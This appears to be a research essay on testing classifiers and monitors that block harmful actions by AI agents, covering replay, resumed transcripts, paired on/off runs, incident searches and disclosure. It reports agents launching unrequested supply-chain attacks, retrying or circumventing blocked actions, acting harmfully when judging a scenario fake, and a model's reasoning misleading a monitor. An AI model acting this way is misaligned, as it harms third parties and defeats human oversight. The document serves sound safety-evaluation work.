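OpenAI tests what an agent does immediately after auto-review, an automated check on the agent's actions, denies an action. The agent can stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a poor configuration to bypass the check. OpenAI counts the last two as failures and reports that Astra never attempted to circumvent auto-review. However, the tasks are ordinary knowledge work, and an agent that has spent twenty hours trying to break into something may react differently to a denial.

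Resuming a transcript also has problems. In Anthropic's longer continuations, another Claude model made up the tool results, which may not match what a real system would have returned. The transcript already contains many harmful steps, which may make the agent more likely to continue in the same way. The agent may also realise that it is in a simulation. When Anthropic built simulated hacking scenarios, its models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they described at least part of the situation as fake. A simulation might therefore make an agent look more persistent than it would be against a real target.

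If a person is directing the misuse, the tester also needs someone to play that person, because even if the agent accepts the denial, the user might reword the request.

### Running the agent with the classifier on and off

Paired runs avoid the recording altogether. The tester gives agents the same tasks in the same closed environment, with the classifier on in half of the runs and off in the other half, and counts how often the harm occurs. The share of harm that the classifier prevents is

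(rate with it off − rate with it on) / rate with it off.

This includes everything that happens after a block, such as retries, workarounds and abandoned tasks. It also measures how much legitimate work the agent still finishes, which replay can't measure.

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows what is lost without the "on" runs. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the maintainers in this test were simulated. The Next Web reported that with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, an early version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real targets will later install. The result is strong evidence about the model's behaviour in that setting, but it is compatible with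 almost any performance by the classifiers:

| Invented attack rate with classifiers on | Share of attacks prevented |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 14% |

Astra would also need more than one "on" condition, because an attack that nobody requested falls more naturally under OpenAI's separate monitor for unauthorised actions than under its cyber classifiers. Testing with neither, with each alone and with both would show which one stops the attacks. Reporting the number of tasks completed alongside the attack rate would show if the cyber classifiers had blocked every task at the first message, since both numbers would then fall to zero.

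The number of runs needed depends on the size of the drop a tester wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 29.2% to 15%, a tester needs about 130 independent runs with the classifiers on and another 130 with them off. Detecting a drop to 2% would take only about 25 of each. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. At 20 hours per run, 260 runs would take 5,200 hours of agent time.

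Comparing one run with the classifier on to one with it off would be close to useless. The internal research model stopped its attack in one run when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic resumed the run from that point many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If the classifier had been on in the original run, someone could easily have credited it with an outcome that was due to luck.

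Another design wastes fewer runs by comparing continuations from the same starting point. The tester starts with the classifier scoring but not blocking, and saves the state of the environment when the score first reaches the threshold. From there, the tester runs several continuations with the block and several without it, so everything before the first block is identical in the two groups. This design still has the problems of resuming from a saved state, but they should distort the comparison between groups less than the absolute rates, because any unrealistic detail affects both groups.

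OpenAI already has some of the data needed for this check. Its honeypot tests offered agents tempting targets outside the assigned task, while safeguards in observation-only mode monitored the agents without intervening. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the targets in 56% of tests that simulated the benchmark environment. OpenAI could calculate how many of those attempts the safeguards would have blocked in time, but its announcement reports only the attempts.

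Astra made no attempts in the same tests, which is hard to reconcile with the 29.2% figure unless the setting matters a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in a change log that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. This also applies to classifiers, so a good result in one simulated environment would still need to be repeated in others.

Replay is the sensible first step because testers can easily run it on every recording. They can then drop any classifier that never fires before the harm occurs. Resuming is worthwhile for runs that the classifier blocked, especially when the product lets the agent continue after a block. Paired runs suit the few most important claims, such as a promise that customers can't use an agent to break into real systems.

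### Finding the trajectories to replay

A replay can only include incidents that someone has found. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation. To save time, it had an AI agent do the searching, and the agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

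Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

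This search is far more thorough than the first, and it is reassuring that it found the January incident again. The scan found all four known incidents, but that is a small test. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan. The first stage could also have missed an agent that did damage entirely inside a private network and left no sign of internet access.

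The second stage might also have a weakness. Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that a real attack was simulated, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the Claude model that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts was also given this kind of reasoning.

Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts could leave many incidents undetected. If staff read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, the upper limit on the share with an incident would be about 0.1%, or around 470,000 of the 472 million discarded. A better check would be for the developer to hide a few hundred transcripts of different types of staged incidents in the collection and count how many remain after screening.

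How a developer finds incidents can also bias the replay. If the monitor that found them resembles the classifier under test, the classifier will probably recognise most of them, because cases that both miss never enter the test set. AISI discovered its incident from unusual network traffic, not from the text of the transcripts. Cases found this way are especially valuable for a replay.

### What a replay report should disclose

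A developer who writes that a classifier "would have blocked" an incident should publish enough for a reader to check the claim:

- **The behaviour and the harm.** The report should name the step that counts as the first harmful effect in each run, and say whether the developer chose it before seeing the scores.
- **The search.** Readers need the number of transcripts searched, the method, any known gaps and the number of runs behind each incident. Anthropic's four incidents, for example, involved seven runs.
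- **The classifier.** This means its version and threshold, whether it was in use at the time, and whether the developer built or trained it after learning of the incident.
- **The input.** The report should say whether the classifier received the system prompt, the model's reasoning and the tool results, and how the replay handled truncation and summaries.
- **The response.** It should be clear whether a positive score ends the session, denies one action or only alerts someone, and whether the software waits for the verdict.
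- **The results for each run.** The positions of the first block and the first harmful effect are more useful than the percentage of steps flagged.
- **The controls.** These should include legitimate runs on the same subject, with the number blocked.
- **What happened after the block.** If the developer resumed the runs or compared the classifier on and off, the report should give the number of repetitions, the number of steps and the source of the tool results. If it did neither, it should describe the result as the classifier's first response to a recording, not as harm prevented.
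- **The recordings, where publication is safe.** Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can run their own classifiers on it. Developers can also train on a public transcript, so later replays should state whether the classifier has already seen it.
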